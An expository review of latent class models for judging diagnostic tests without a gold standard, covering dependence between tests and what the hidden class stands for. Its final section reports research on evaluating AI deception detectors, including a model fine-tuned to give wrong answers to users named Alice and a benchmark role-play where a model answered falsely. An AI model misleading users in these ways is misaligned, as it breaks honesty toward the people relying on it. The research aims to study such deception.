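Pepe and Janes used data on three tests for hearing impairment in 666 subjects whose true status was known from a gold standard. They fitted the three-test model without using that information and then compared its estimates with the truth:

| | True value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 42% | 54% |
| Test 1, sensitivity | 66.4% | 84.1% |
| Test 2, sensitivity | 62.5% | 76.2% |
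| Test 3, sensitivity | 75.1% | 89.8% |
| Test 1, false-positive rate | 40.1% | 12.9% |
| Test 2, false-positive rate | 36.0% | 13.3% |
| Test 3, false-positive rate | 53.7% | 31.2% |

The three tests are poor, with values of J between 0.21 and 0.27, but the model's estimates are between 0.59 and 0.71. An investigator without the gold standard would therefore have concluded that the tests were fairly good.

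All three tests were positive in 207 subjects. The model gives each of these subjects a 99% probability of being impaired, but only 131 were. The other 76 had normal hearing, when about 30 would be expected if the tests' errors were unrelated. Similarly, all three tests missed 38 impaired subjects, when about nine would be expected. Only 13–15% of the covariance between each pair of tests came from real differences in hearing status. The rest came from shared errors, but the model treated all of the covariance as evidence of accuracy.

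Pepe and Janes could reject conditional independence (p < 0.001), but only because they knew who was impaired. The three test results alone gave no evidence against it. The model's estimates also supported a simple diagnostic rule of treating a subject as impaired if at least two tests were positive. The estimated probability of impairment was at least 78% for every such pattern of results and at most 24% for every other pattern. But the rule flagged 42% of the subjects with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing.

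Pepe and Janes cautioned strongly against using latent class analysis with only three tests. They extended the argument to more than three tests, because some assumption about dependence always remains untestable, and wrote that "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific." The abstract of the journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder. In it, they ask investigators to justify their assumptions about dependence carefully, using a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests produce their results.

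### Compared with treating a reference as perfect

People who assume conditional independence despite this bias usually argue that the alternatives are worse. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) concluded from simulations that wrongly assuming conditional independence is much better than wrongly assuming that one test is perfect.

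The worked example supports them. If an investigator treats test 2 as the truth, test 1 has an apparent sensitivity of 63.3%, which is 17 points too low, while the latent class estimate is 11 points too high. For test 3, the apparent sensitivity is 56.7%, while the latent class estimate is correct. The latent class estimates of specificity are also closer to the truth for both tests.

Shared errors also affect the comparison with an imperfect reference, but there they work against another bias. With c as the covariance among the diseased and e as the covariance among the healthy, Subtil and colleagues show that dependence adds

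[πc + (1 − π)e] / P(R positive)

to the apparent sensitivity, where R is the reference. In the example, unrelated errors in the reference lower test 1's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 56.7%, and the shared misses raise it again by 6.7 points. Positive dependence therefore need not make a test look better than it is, a possibility that *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* also raises. The latent class model corrects for the unrelated errors, so nothing offsets the effect of the shared ones.

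In the hearing data, treating an existing test as a perfect reference therefore gives better estimates of a new test's accuracy than the latent class model does. Test 1's true sensitivity is 66.4%. The estimate is 74.8% with test 2 as the reference, 67.6% with test 3, and 84.1% with the latent class model. In all six ways of choosing one test to evaluate and another as the reference, the apparent sensitivity and specificity are both closer to the truth than the model's estimates. The simpler method does worse for the reference test itself, because the investigator assumes that test is never wrong.

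The hearing tests are much weaker than the tests Keddie and colleagues simulated, and most of the agreement between the hearing tests comes from shared errors. Which method is less biased therefore depends on how much of the agreement comes from shared errors. Data from three tests in one population are not enough to estimate this amount, because the basic model already uses all seven free proportions and leaves none for estimating dependence.

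## Modelling dependence and trying to detect it

Adding a fourth test in one population raises the number of free proportions from seven to 15 and the number of unknowns from seven to nine, so investigators can use the remaining six proportions to estimate dependence. Four tests form six pairs, and each pair may share errors among people with the condition, among people without it, or both. That makes 12 possible dependence terms, too many to estimate from six proportions. Investigators therefore have to decide which tests share errors, or assume a simple pattern that covers them all.

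### Covariance terms for chosen pairs

The most direct repair is to add a covariance for each pair of tests that might share errors. If c is the covariance of tests 1 and 2 among people with the condition, then in that group

P(both positive) = Se₁Se₂ + c

P(only test 1 positive) = Se₁(1 − Se₂) − c

P(only test 2 positive) = (1 − Se₁)Se₂ − c

P(both negative) = (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + c.

A second covariance, e, does the same for people without the condition, with 1 − Sp in place of Se. *Sensitivity of diagnostic tests for human soil-transmitted helminth infections* includes both covariances, because all the tests it compares depend on someone finding worm eggs under a microscope. No probability can be negative, so c is at most min(Se₁, Se₂) − Se₁Se₂. For two tests that each have a sensitivity of 80%, the limit is 0.16.

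This approach goes back to Vacek's work in 1985. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, gave it a Bayesian form, because classical methods need at least four tests to reach a unique answer and many studies have fewer. With three tests, a single covariance term already makes eight unknowns for seven free proportions. Each row below reproduces every total in the worked example of shared misses exactly:

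| Assumed dependence between tests 1 and 2 | Prevalence | Tests 1 and 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | Se 91.4%, Sp 90.0% | Se 80.0%, Sp 87.6% |
| Among the diseased, 0.080 (true values) | 20.0% | Se 80.0%, Sp 90.0% | Se 80.0%, Sp 90.0% |
| Among the diseased, 0.135 | 24.0% | Se 68.3%, Sp 90.0% | Se 80.0%, Sp 93.7% |
| Among the healthy, 0.024 | 14.0% | Se 91.4%, Sp 87.0% | Se 95.4%, Sp 87.6% |

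Only prior information can favor one row over another, and few experts could say whether a covariance is closer to 0.08 or 0.13. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* therefore prefers a 2006 version by Berkvens and colleagues that replaces covariances with conditional probabilities. In the second row, test 2 detects 90% of the cases that test 1 detects and 40% of those that test 1 misses. A clinician who knows both tests could at least form an opinion about those figures.

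Covariances describe pairs of tests, so they may not fully capture errors that three or more tests share. If all three tests in the worked example have trouble with the same fifth of cases, every pair has a covariance of 0.08, and all three tests miss 9.0% of cases. A model with the right covariance for every pair but no further terms would predict only 5.6%. Investigators can add terms for larger groups of tests, but the limits that keep every probability between 0 and 1 then become hard to work out.

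### A random effect shared by several tests

Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a different repair in 1996. They assumed that people with the same true status differ in some unmeasured characteristic, such as the severity of their disease, that affects several tests at once. Let z stand for this characteristic, with a standard normal distribution. Test j then detects a person with the condition with probability

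Φ(a_j + b_j z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and b_j measures how strongly the test responds to z. Among people with the same z, the tests are independent. Averaging over everyone with the condition gives the test's overall sensitivity:

Se_j = Φ( a_j / √(1 + b_j²) ).

A test with a = 1.19 and b = 1, for example, has a sensitivity of 80%. It detects 58% of cases one standard deviation below average severity, 88% of average cases and 99% of those one standard deviation above. Two such tests both miss the same case 8.7% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated. The same formula, with different values of a and b, applies to people without the condition, some of whom may have another infection that causes false positives on several tests.

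A random effect needs only one extra number per test in each group instead of one per pair, and it covers errors shared by any number of tests. But it also restricts the pattern of dependence. We can think of each test as having an underlying score that gives a positive result when it exceeds a threshold. The model implies that the scores of tests i and j have the correlation

ρ_ij = b_i b_j / √( (1 + b_i²)(1 + b_j²) ).

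Suppose tests 1 and 2 both detect antibodies and tests 3 and 4 both detect the parasite, as in a well-known data set on visceral leishmaniasis. The tests in each pair may share errors with each other but not with the other pair. The model cannot represent this, because tests 1 and 3 are independent only if b₁ or b₃ is zero, which would make one of the two pairs independent as well. If all the b's are positive, as researchers usually assume, the model cannot represent negative dependence either.

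*Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for schistosomiasis, describes an even stricter model with a single b for all the tests in each group, which makes every pair of scores equally correlated. In *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang instead used several unobserved variables, one for each biological phenomenon that the tests measure. This can represent the two separate pairs, but it adds more unknowns.

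### Log-linear interaction terms

The log-linear model gives every pattern of results a weight and divides by the total to get probabilities. If y_j is 1 when test j is positive and 0 when it is negative, then in each group

log(weight) = Σ λ_j y_j + Σ λ_jl y_j y_l,

where the second sum runs over the pairs that may be dependent. The interaction term λ_jl is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and it is zero for an independent pair.

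In the worked example, tests 1 and 2 have λ₁ = λ₂ = −0.405 and λ₁₂ = 2.603 among people with the condition. The weights are 1 for two negative results, 0.67 for each pattern with one positive result and 6 for two positive results. Dividing each weight by their total, 8.33, gives probabilities of 12%, 8%, 8% and 72%, as it should. Each test's sensitivity is the total probability of the patterns in which it is positive, here 8% + 72% = 80%.

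Weights are always positive, so the model needs no limits on its terms. Like covariances, pairwise interactions do not separately describe errors shared by three or more tests. In the example where all three tests have trouble with the same fifth of cases, a model with pairwise interactions would estimate that all three miss 9.3%, much closer to the true 9.0% than the covariance model's 5.6%.

Log-linear models are also fast, because the software works with a table of counts instead of individual patients. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) timed several models on one simulated data set of 2,000 people. The log-linear model took 1.3 seconds, a covariance model 4.1 seconds and a random-effect model about 51 minutes.

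### How much the assumed structure matters

Keddie and colleagues simulated patients who each had five tests, to find out what happens when investigators assume the wrong dependence structure. One test resembled a bacterial culture, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 99%. The other four resembled antibody tests, with typical sensitivities of 65% and specificities of 90%, and their errors were unrelated to those of the culture. In the four scenarios, the antibody tests shared a random effect among the diseased only, among the healthy only, in both groups or in neither. Each scenario had 1,000 data sets of 500 patients, half of whom had the disease.

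The estimates were furthest off for the culture, whose errors were unrelated to those of the other tests. When the antibody tests shared misses and the fitted model assumed independence, the 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of data sets. When the culture detected cases that most of the antibody tests had missed, the model counted these correct results as false alarms, which is also why test 3's specificity was low in the worked example. Coverage was 8.4% with a model that allowed for dependence only among the healthy, and 96.9% with one that allowed for it among the diseased.

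Ignoring shared false alarms caused less error, and the interval for the culture's sensitivity contained the true value in 81% of data sets. Keddie and colleagues attribute the difference to the antibody tests' specificity, which was higher than their sensitivity, so there were fewer false alarms that the tests could have in common.

They recommend modelling dependence between tests among diseased people even when investigators are unsure whether it exists, because doing so reduced efficiency by at most 2% when the tests were in fact independent. The most general model, with dependence in both groups, was harder to use, and they had to discard between 3% and 13% of its results because the sampler had not converged. The simulation also favored the random-effect models because they assumed the same structure that generated the data, a random effect with equal influence on all four antibody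 tests. It therefore shows the benefit of choosing the right structure, but not whether a random effect still helps when the dependence has another form.

Keddie and colleagues then reanalyzed data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from 320 adults with fever at a hospital in northeast Thailand. The patients had a culture and four antibody tests, and every analysis assumed that the culture never gave a false positive. The table shows how the results changed with the dependence assumed among the antibody tests. The last two columns give the number of patients that each model predicted would be positive or negative on all five tests:

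| Assumed dependence | Culture, Se (95% interval) | IHA antibody test, Sp | ELISA antibody test, Sp | All positive (observed: 69) | All negative (observed: 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% (53–69%) | 87% | 97% | 49 | 55 |
| Among the infected | 60% (52–69%) | 84% | 97% | 63 | 50 |
| Among the uninfected | 74% (59–97%) | 75% | 88% | 49 | 62 |
| In both groups | 67% (57–79%) | 76% | 95% | 65 | 58 |

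If the antibody tests share false alarms, a patient who is positive on several of them but negative on culture may be uninfected. Otherwise, the culture probably missed an infection. Assuming shared false alarms therefore raises the culture's estimated sensitivity and lowers the estimated number of infections. Since the culture is assumed to be perfectly specific, the sensitivity estimate of 60% implies about 23% more infections than the estimate of 74%.

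The model with dependence in both groups had the best predictive performance, but the two models with dependence in one group were close behind, and those two give the lowest and the highest estimates of the culture's sensitivity. The data count against independence, since the independence model predicted 49 patients with five positive results and there were 69. But they give only weak grounds for choosing among the models that allow dependence.

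### Different structures with the same fit

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased if investigators model dependence but choose the wrong form for it. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right. They found that this problem persists even in very large samples.

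In some cases the fit is exactly the same. Add a fourth test to the worked example, also with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, whose errors are unrelated to those of the other three. The two explanations below then give identical probabilities for all 16 patterns of results:

| | True explanation | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent pair | Tests 1 and 2, among the diseased | Tests 3 and 4, among the healthy |
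| Covariance | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Prevalence | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Tests 1 and 2 | Se 80.0%, Sp 90.0% | Se 91.4%, Sp 90.0% |
| Tests 3 and 4 | Se 80.0%, Sp 90.0% | Se 80.0%, Sp 87.6% |

The alternative explanation comes from again moving the same 281 cases into the healthy group. Tests 3 and 4 each detect 80% of these cases, so they are often both positive. With the cases labelled healthy, these joint positives look like shared false alarms.

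Both explanations have ten unknowns, and the data supply 15 free proportions, so there are enough equations. Once investigators choose a structure, the data determine its parameters, apart from the usual mirror solution. But investigators can't choose between the two structures from the data alone. They also need to know something about the tests, for example that tests 1 and 2 both detect antibodies while tests 3 and 4 have nothing in common.

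### Why the misfit appears in the wrong pair

Investigators who lack such knowledge often fit the independence model first and look for pairs of tests that it fits badly. Qu and colleagues suggested plotting residual correlations to find these pairs. A pair's residual correlation is its observed correlation minus the correlation that the fitted model predicts. If the 95% interval for the residual correlation excludes zero, the investigator adds a dependence term for that pair.

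Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested how well this works. They simulated four tests, with dependence only between tests 1 and 2 and only among people with the condition. They varied the sample size from 500 to 5,000, the prevalence between 20% and 50%, each sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 90%, and the strength of the dependence. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of the 504 resulting settings.

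The residual correlations pointed to tests 1 and 2 in 12.1% of data sets and to tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 64.9%. Chi-squared statistics for each pair did no better, at about 10% and 50%. More data did not solve the problem:

| Data sets | Residuals point to tests 1 and 2 | Residuals point to tests 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| 500 people | 7.2% | 46.6% |
| 5,000 people | 17.3% | 80.0% |
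| Weaker dependence | 15.3% | 54.8% |
| Stronger dependence | 9.2% | 74.3% |

Stronger dependence between tests 1 and 2 even made it less likely that the residuals would point to them.

The independence model attributes all agreement between tests to the condition and tends to fit the pair that agrees most. In one setting, all four tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity, and half the people had the condition. Without dependence, every pair would have agreed on 82% of people. Shared misses raised this to 87% for tests 1 and 2. The fitted model predicted 86% for that pair but only 79% for tests 3 and 4, which still agreed on 82%.

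To fit tests 1 and 2, the model had to count many of the diseased people both tests missed as healthy, which made tests 3 and 4 appear less specific than they were. The model therefore predicted less agreement between tests 3 and 4 than was observed, and the difference appeared as a residual. Moving cases as in the four-test example above lowers the predicted agreement to 78%, close to the 79% that Okkaoglu and colleagues found.

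The residuals correctly show where the independence model fits badly, but they don't show which term to add. If an investigator adds a covariance between tests 3 and 4 among the healthy, the fit can become perfect, because the model then matches the alternative explanation in the table above. In that example, the estimated sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 would still be 91.4% instead of the true 80%, and the good fit would make the error harder to suspect.

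Residual correlations correctly identified the dependent pair in a few settings. In one, tests 1 and 2 had a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, and tests 3 and 4 had 90%. The two accurate tests agreed most often, so the model fitted them and left the dependence between the weak ones as a residual. In every data set, the plot showed only tests 1 and 2 as dependent. But the independence model's estimates were already unbiased in that setting, so the investigator did not need to find the dependent pair.

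Okkaoglu and colleagues instead suggest adding terms one at a time and comparing the models with an information criterion, a score that rewards good fit and penalizes extra parameters. This may help in some cases, but it cannot distinguish between the two explanations in the four-test example, because they fit equally well and have the same number of parameters.

*Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test*, for example, used residuals in this way when analyzing four screening tests. The independence model fitted very badly (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁹), and the residual between visual inspection and colposcopy with biopsy was large. Adding a dependence term for that pair improved the fit, but it was still poor (p = 0.016). A second term, for the Pap smear and colposcopy with biopsy, raised the p-value to 0.12. Dependence between visual inspection and colposcopy is plausible because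 both involve a clinician looking at the cervix. That is a better reason for including the first term than the residual was, because dependence between the other two tests could have produced the same residual.

They also tried a model with three latent classes instead of two. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* warns that unmodelled dependence can distort information criteria and make the population seem to have more classes than it does.

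Tests of overall fit only have to detect that independence is wrong somewhere, which is easier, but they often miss the problem too. Across all the settings in the 2024 simulations, the overall chi-squared test detected a misfit in 67.5% of data sets, and in 50.7% of those with 500 people. The 95% intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained the true values only about 18% of the time, and the typical estimate was 9 percentage points too high. Many investigators would therefore have had a model that passed the fit test but gave inaccurate estimates of sensitivity.

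A poor fit does not prove that the estimates are wrong, either. Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated data resembling a study of four HIV tests, two of which shared errors. The independence model fitted badly, with an average deviance between 54 and 79 when a good fit would give about 15, but its estimates of accuracy were unbiased. The two tests that did not share errors each detected more than 99% of infections and had specificities of about 97% and 92%, so they probably had the most influence on whom the model classified as infected.

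### Allowing every pair to be dependent

Another way to avoid choosing a pair is to include an interaction term for every pair and use a shrinkage prior, which pulls each term towards zero unless the data give strong evidence against zero. Okkaoglu and colleagues tried three such priors in log-linear models. Their simulated data resembled the HIV study, the leishmaniasis study with its two separate pairs, a study of five tests for tuberculosis in children, and the melioidosis scenario of Keddie and colleagues.

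For the first three scenarios, the models allowed interactions between tests only among people with the condition. They converged in 99.5% of data sets, and their estimates were about as good as those from a model with exactly the right pairs of interacting tests. For the melioidosis scenario, where the antibody tests were dependent in people with and without the condition, the models allowed interactions in both groups. Only 78.0% of these models converged, and with 5,000 patients the figure fell to between 43% and 59%. Their estimates were less biased than those from a model that assumed independence, but clearly worse than those from a model with the right pairs.

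The researchers attribute the failures to an excessive number of parameters. Five tests have 20 possible interactions, which together with the 11 basic unknowns use up all 31 free proportions. But the HIV and leishmaniasis models also had as many unknowns as free proportions, 15 of each, and they did converge. A more likely reason is that those models allowed dependence in only one group. When both groups can have it, the same data can have explanations as different as the two in the four-test example. This would also explain why larger samples made convergence worse.

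If so, the good results depended on knowing that the healthy group had no dependence. This was true of the simulated data, but an investigator with real data would have to justify assuming it. In the four-test example, assuming that dependence occurs only among the diseased rules out the alternative explanation, which would be a mistake if the tests really did share false alarms. Okkaoglu and colleagues also used shrinkage priors only on data generated by a log-linear model, so we don't know how well the priors work with other forms of dependence.

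The priors were less reliable at identifying which pairs were dependent. With 2,000 people, the 95% interval for a true interaction excluded zero in every data set for HIV, about half for leishmaniasis and tuberculosis, and 13–15% for melioidosis. This matters less if the goal is to estimate accuracy, since a model can include an interaction term even when it is uncertain whether the term differs from zero.

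Even knowing which pairs of tests were dependent did not guarantee good estimates. In the tuberculosis scenario, the researchers simulated 2,000 children from a log-linear model and fitted the same model to the data. It still overestimated the sensitivities of two tests by about 7 points on average. The bias shrank substantially with 5,000 children, so most of it came from having too little information. Only 20–30% of the children had tuberculosis, and the model had to estimate both the accuracy of the tests and their dependence from this group.

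The multivariate probit model also allows every pair of tests to be dependent. Like the random-effect model, it gives each test an underlying score, but it lets every pair of scores have its own correlation in each group. Five tests have ten correlations per group, and a random effect has only five b's to produce them. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models with each other and with a model that assumes independence. It calls the random-effect model "latent trait". In its simulations, 20% of people had the disease.

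The table shows results for tests with sensitivities of 55–70% whose scores had widely varying correlations, from 0.10 to 0.65 among the diseased. Each figure is the typical error in sensitivity plus the typical error in specificity, in percentage points, and the ranges cover different priors for the correlations:

| Model | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Random effect | 11.1–12.4 | 13.3–13.7 |
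| Multivariate probit | 8.8–11.1 | 4.2–6.1 |

With 3,000 people, the random-effect model did worse than the model that assumes independence, and worse than it had with 300. Its b's determine both the correlations and the sensitivities, so b's that approximated the varied correlations distorted the accuracy estimates. When Cerullo and colleagues generated the data from a random effect instead, both models had errors of about 6–7 points with 3,000 people, compared with 12.4 for the model that assumes independence.

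This qualifies the advice of Keddie and colleagues to include a random effect as a precaution. A random effect works if the tests share one source of difficulty to varying degrees, but it can do harm if some pairs are closely related and others are not. It can also increase error in small samples. When the tests were independent and only about 60 people had the disease, the random-effect model's error was 12–13 points, compared with 9 for the independence model. The probit model matched the independence model if its prior allowed negative as well as positive correlations.

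Dependence also mattered less when the tests were more sensitive. With sensitivities of 86–92.5%, the independence model's error was below 6 points in samples of 3,000, even though the underlying scores were as strongly correlated as before. Tests that miss few cases can have few misses in common, which limits their covariance. The largest possible covariance between two tests among the diseased is 0.23 if both have a sensitivity of 65%, but 0.09 if both have a sensitivity of 90%.

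Cerullo and colleagues conclude that the probit model is the safer choice, and their evidence is strong when correlations vary between tests. But the best results came from a prior that required positive correlations among four of the tests and left their correlations with the fifth, the reference test, unrestricted. That prior matched the simulated data, in which the correlations with the reference test were weak. The researchers also gave every model a prior for the reference test's sensitivity and specificity, centred on or near the true values. Investigators with such information about one test can expect to benefit from the more flexible probit model. The simulations did not test how it performs when nobody knows the accuracy of any test, or which tests are likely to fail together.

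## What the hidden class stands for

A latent class model divides people into groups, and investigators call one of them "diseased". The calculation doesn't justify that name, because it uses only the test results and finds whichever division best explains how the tests agree. A model can represent the dependence between tests correctly, fit the data well, and still estimate how accurately the tests detect something other than the disease.

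### An accuracy without a defined target

Pepe and Janes list this objection first among their criticisms, citing earlier work by Pepe and Todd Alonzo. Investigators who use latent class analysis report how accurately a test detects a disease they have not defined clinically, so in Pepe and Janes's view the reported accuracy is not well defined either.

In their hearing data, only 54% of the people whom the model classified as probably impaired had impaired hearing, so the hidden class is better described as "people who do badly on these three tests". The model's sensitivities may be fair estimates of how well each test identifies that group, but they are far too high for hearing impairment.

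Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, compared several approaches and listed the advantages of a composite reference standard, a fixed rule for combining existing tests. It is explicitly defined, does not depend on the new test's results, and is easy to interpret. A latent class lacks the first two advantages, since the new test's results help determine who belongs to it. But an explicit definition can still be the wrong one, as when some infected people do not meet the definition "positive on culture or microscopy".

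### Tying the class to tuberculosis

Defenders of latent class models reply that investigators usually know something about how their tests work. Keddie (2024), in a doctoral thesis, argues that investigators should build reliable knowledge, such as the high specificity of microbiological tests, into the model as a prior distribution, partly because this makes the results easier to interpret. Biological knowledge can also guide the model's structure. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* points out that latent class models assume all the tests correspond to the same underlying disease state. If they don't, investigators can give different tests different hidden variables.

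*Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* does this for tuberculosis outside the lungs. The researchers reanalyzed samples from about 900 adults at a hospital in New Delhi who had suspected tuberculosis of the lymph nodes, the membranes around the brain (meningitis) or the lining of the lungs (pleuritis). Every sample had a culture, smear microscopy and Xpert (a genetic test), which all look for the bacterium. The fourth test looked for a reaction in the body, which other diseases can also cause. For lymph nodes, this test examined cells or tissue, and for the other two forms it measured adenosine deaminase, an enzyme in white blood cells.

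The researchers drew a diagram of what each of the four tests measures and used four classes, one for each combination of tuberculosis present or absent and bodily reaction present or absent. A two-class model would have treated all four tests as measures of tuberculosis. In the four-class model, the accuracy of each test depended only on what it measures. The researchers also included a random effect for the number of bacteria, because a sample with few bacteria can be negative on several tests at once. In lymph nodes, the estimated specificity of the cell and tissue examination was 91.7% for the cell changes it looks for, but 83.5% for tuberculosis.

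The original study had judged Xpert against four composite standards, which required at least one, two, three or all four tests to be positive. Each gave a different answer for Xpert. The latent class model gives one set of estimates for Xpert and also estimates the accuracy of the composites:

| | Lymph nodes | Meningitis | Pleuritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xpert | Se 86.6%, Sp 98.5% | Se 52.6%, Sp 99.5% | Se 37.7%, Sp 96.9% |
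| Composite, one or more positive | Se 99.8%, Sp 83.9% | Se 95.0%, Sp 88.3% | Se 98.9%, Sp 73.7% |
| Composite, two or more | Se 97.1%, Sp 99.6% | Se 64.4%, Sp 98.8% | Se 75.5%, Sp 99.3% |
| Composite, three or more | Se 81.8%, Sp 100% | Se 44.4%, Sp 100% | Se 31.1%, Sp 100% |
| Composite, all four | Se 26.4%, Sp 100% | Se 17.8%, Sp 100% | Se 9.0%, Sp 100% |

Requiring two positive tests works well for lymph nodes but misses about a third of meningitis cases. The strictest rule fails everywhere. For example, 85 patients had lymph node samples that were positive on every test except smear microscopy, which misses most cases. The model gives these patients a probability of tuberculosis close to 100%, but the strictest rule classifies them all as uninfected.

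This is a good argument against simple composites, but it does not show that the latent class estimates are right. The researchers used the model's own probabilities to judge the composites. They also checked independently whether patients with a higher estimated probability of tuberculosis were more likely to have been treated for it. But if the doctors had the same test results when they prescribed, they would tend to treat those patients even if the model were wrong.

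The researchers used uninformative priors, apart from a restriction to rule out the mirror solution, so the priors did not tie the class to tuberculosis in this study either. The link depends on the diagram, particularly on the assumption that finding the bacterium in the sample is equivalent to finding the disease. If an infected patient's sample happened to contain no bacteria, all three microbiological tests would be negative and the model would probably count the patient as uninfected. For the 21 lymph node patients who were positive only on the cell and tissue examination, the estimated probability of tuberculosis was 18%, with a 95% interval of 4–73%. The definition of the class matters most for these patients, and the data provide little information about them.

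### Several targets for one test

A test for *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhea in hospitals, has several possible targets because people can carry the bacterium without being ill. Some strains lack the gene for its toxin, and strains that have the gene do not always produce toxin. *Determination of the performance of a novel diagnostic test for Clostridioides difficile* (Li, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2025) applied eight tests to stool samples from 708 patients in Montreal and fitted a model with four classes. It estimated that 79% of patients did not have the bacterium, 3% carried a strain without the toxin gene, 4% carried a strain with the gene but no toxin, and 14% had toxin in their stool, which counts as infection in the model.

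The same test then has a different accuracy for each target:

| | Bacterium present | Toxin gene present | Toxin present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test for the toxin gene | Se 76%, Sp 99% | Se 90%, Sp 99% | Se 90%, Sp 95% |
| New high-sensitivity assay for toxin A | Se 50%, Sp 98% | Se 59%, Sp 98% | Se 76%, Sp 98% |
| Older cell-based toxin assay | Se 47%, Sp 100% | Se 55%, Sp 100% | Se 71%, Sp 100% |

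The last row shows a limit of the advice to use known specificities as priors. The older assay has a specificity of 100% for all three targets, because anyone with toxin also has the gene and the bacterium. A prior based on that specificity could keep the hidden class from being too narrow, such as severe infection only, but not from being too broad. To prevent that, investigators would also need to know the assay's sensitivity for the target they want.

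Clinical reviewers' diagnoses sometimes differed from the model's estimates. In 23 patients, all the tests for the bacterium and the toxin gene were positive and all the tests for toxin were negative. The reviewers, who had seen the genetic test result, diagnosed infection in all 23, while the model's estimated probability of infection was 13%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tiny amounts of toxin found by the new assays may not be clinically important, although their model counts any toxin as infection. Using eight tests and four classes made the definition of infection explicit, but people still had to choose that definition.

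### Two classes when there are really three

Many studies fit two classes even though patients may be ill, infected without symptoms, or healthy. Keddie describes recent work showing that this can bias estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people are ill, another 1,000 carry the infection without symptoms, and the rest are uninfected. Three tests each detect 95% of ill people and 50% of carriers, and each is positive in 5% of uninfected people. Within each of the three groups, the tests' errors are unrelated. The first two rows below show the true accuracy of each test for two possible definitions of the condition, and the last row shows what the three-test formulas estimate:

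| Condition | Prevalence | Se | Sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 10.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Infection, with or without symptoms | 20.0% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| The model's "diseased" class | 15.4% | 86.1% | 93.8% |

The model's class includes some of the carriers, mostly those who happened to test positive more than once. It therefore matches neither illness nor infection, and no clinical definition would divide the carriers that way. The model still reproduces the observed totals exactly. A fourth test of the same kind would do little to reveal the problem. The model's estimates predict that 845 people would be positive on all four tests, and the true number is 877. In a study of 500 people, the difference would be fewer than two people.

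Allowing for dependence between the tests can make the model correct in two ways. If investigators allow dependence among the diseased, they can treat carriers as cases that all the tests tend to miss, and the hidden class stands for infection. If they allow it among the healthy, they can treat carriers as healthy people whom all the tests tend to flag, and the hidden class stands for illness. Both descriptions match the data exactly, so choosing where to allow dependence can amount to choosing the definition of the disease. Keddie notes that the recent work examined only two-class models that assume independence, and calls for simulations of those that allow dependence.

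Readers can judge such choices only if investigators report them. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), a systematic review of 64 studies, found that most assumed two classes with independent tests. More than a quarter reported nothing readers could use to check the model's assumptions or performance. The review concluded that readers often struggle to judge whether a study's conclusions are valid, partly because the studies offer too little evidence from outside the model.

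Keddie cites a commentary replying that no other satisfactory method exists for estimating accuracy with imperfect reference tests. Keddie concludes that latent class models remain the best option if investigators clearly report all their assumptions. This conclusion is reasonable for tuberculosis, where a culture grows the organism that causes the disease, but less convincing when no test is so directly connected to the condition.

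### Deception as the hidden class

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that deception in AI systems is a condition of this kind. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Whether an output is deceptive in this sense depends on the system's beliefs and goals, not just on whether the output is false. They use "belief" and "goal" pragmatically, so a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict the model's behavior. They identify three problems with labelling examples.

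First, misleading behavior may be only a conditioned response. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. These answers mislead Alice, but the model has probably learned to respond to a cue, and may not be trying to make her believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare the model to a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably not reasoning about what the owner believes. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by changing the scenario, including what the target seems to believe, and observing whether the model's behavior changes.

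Role-play makes labelling difficult too. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding an incident at a secure facility. When the President asked whether the documents there were safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but the response also described the agent's posture and gaze, as a story would. If the model was writing fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts. It very often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers, but rarely did so for prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

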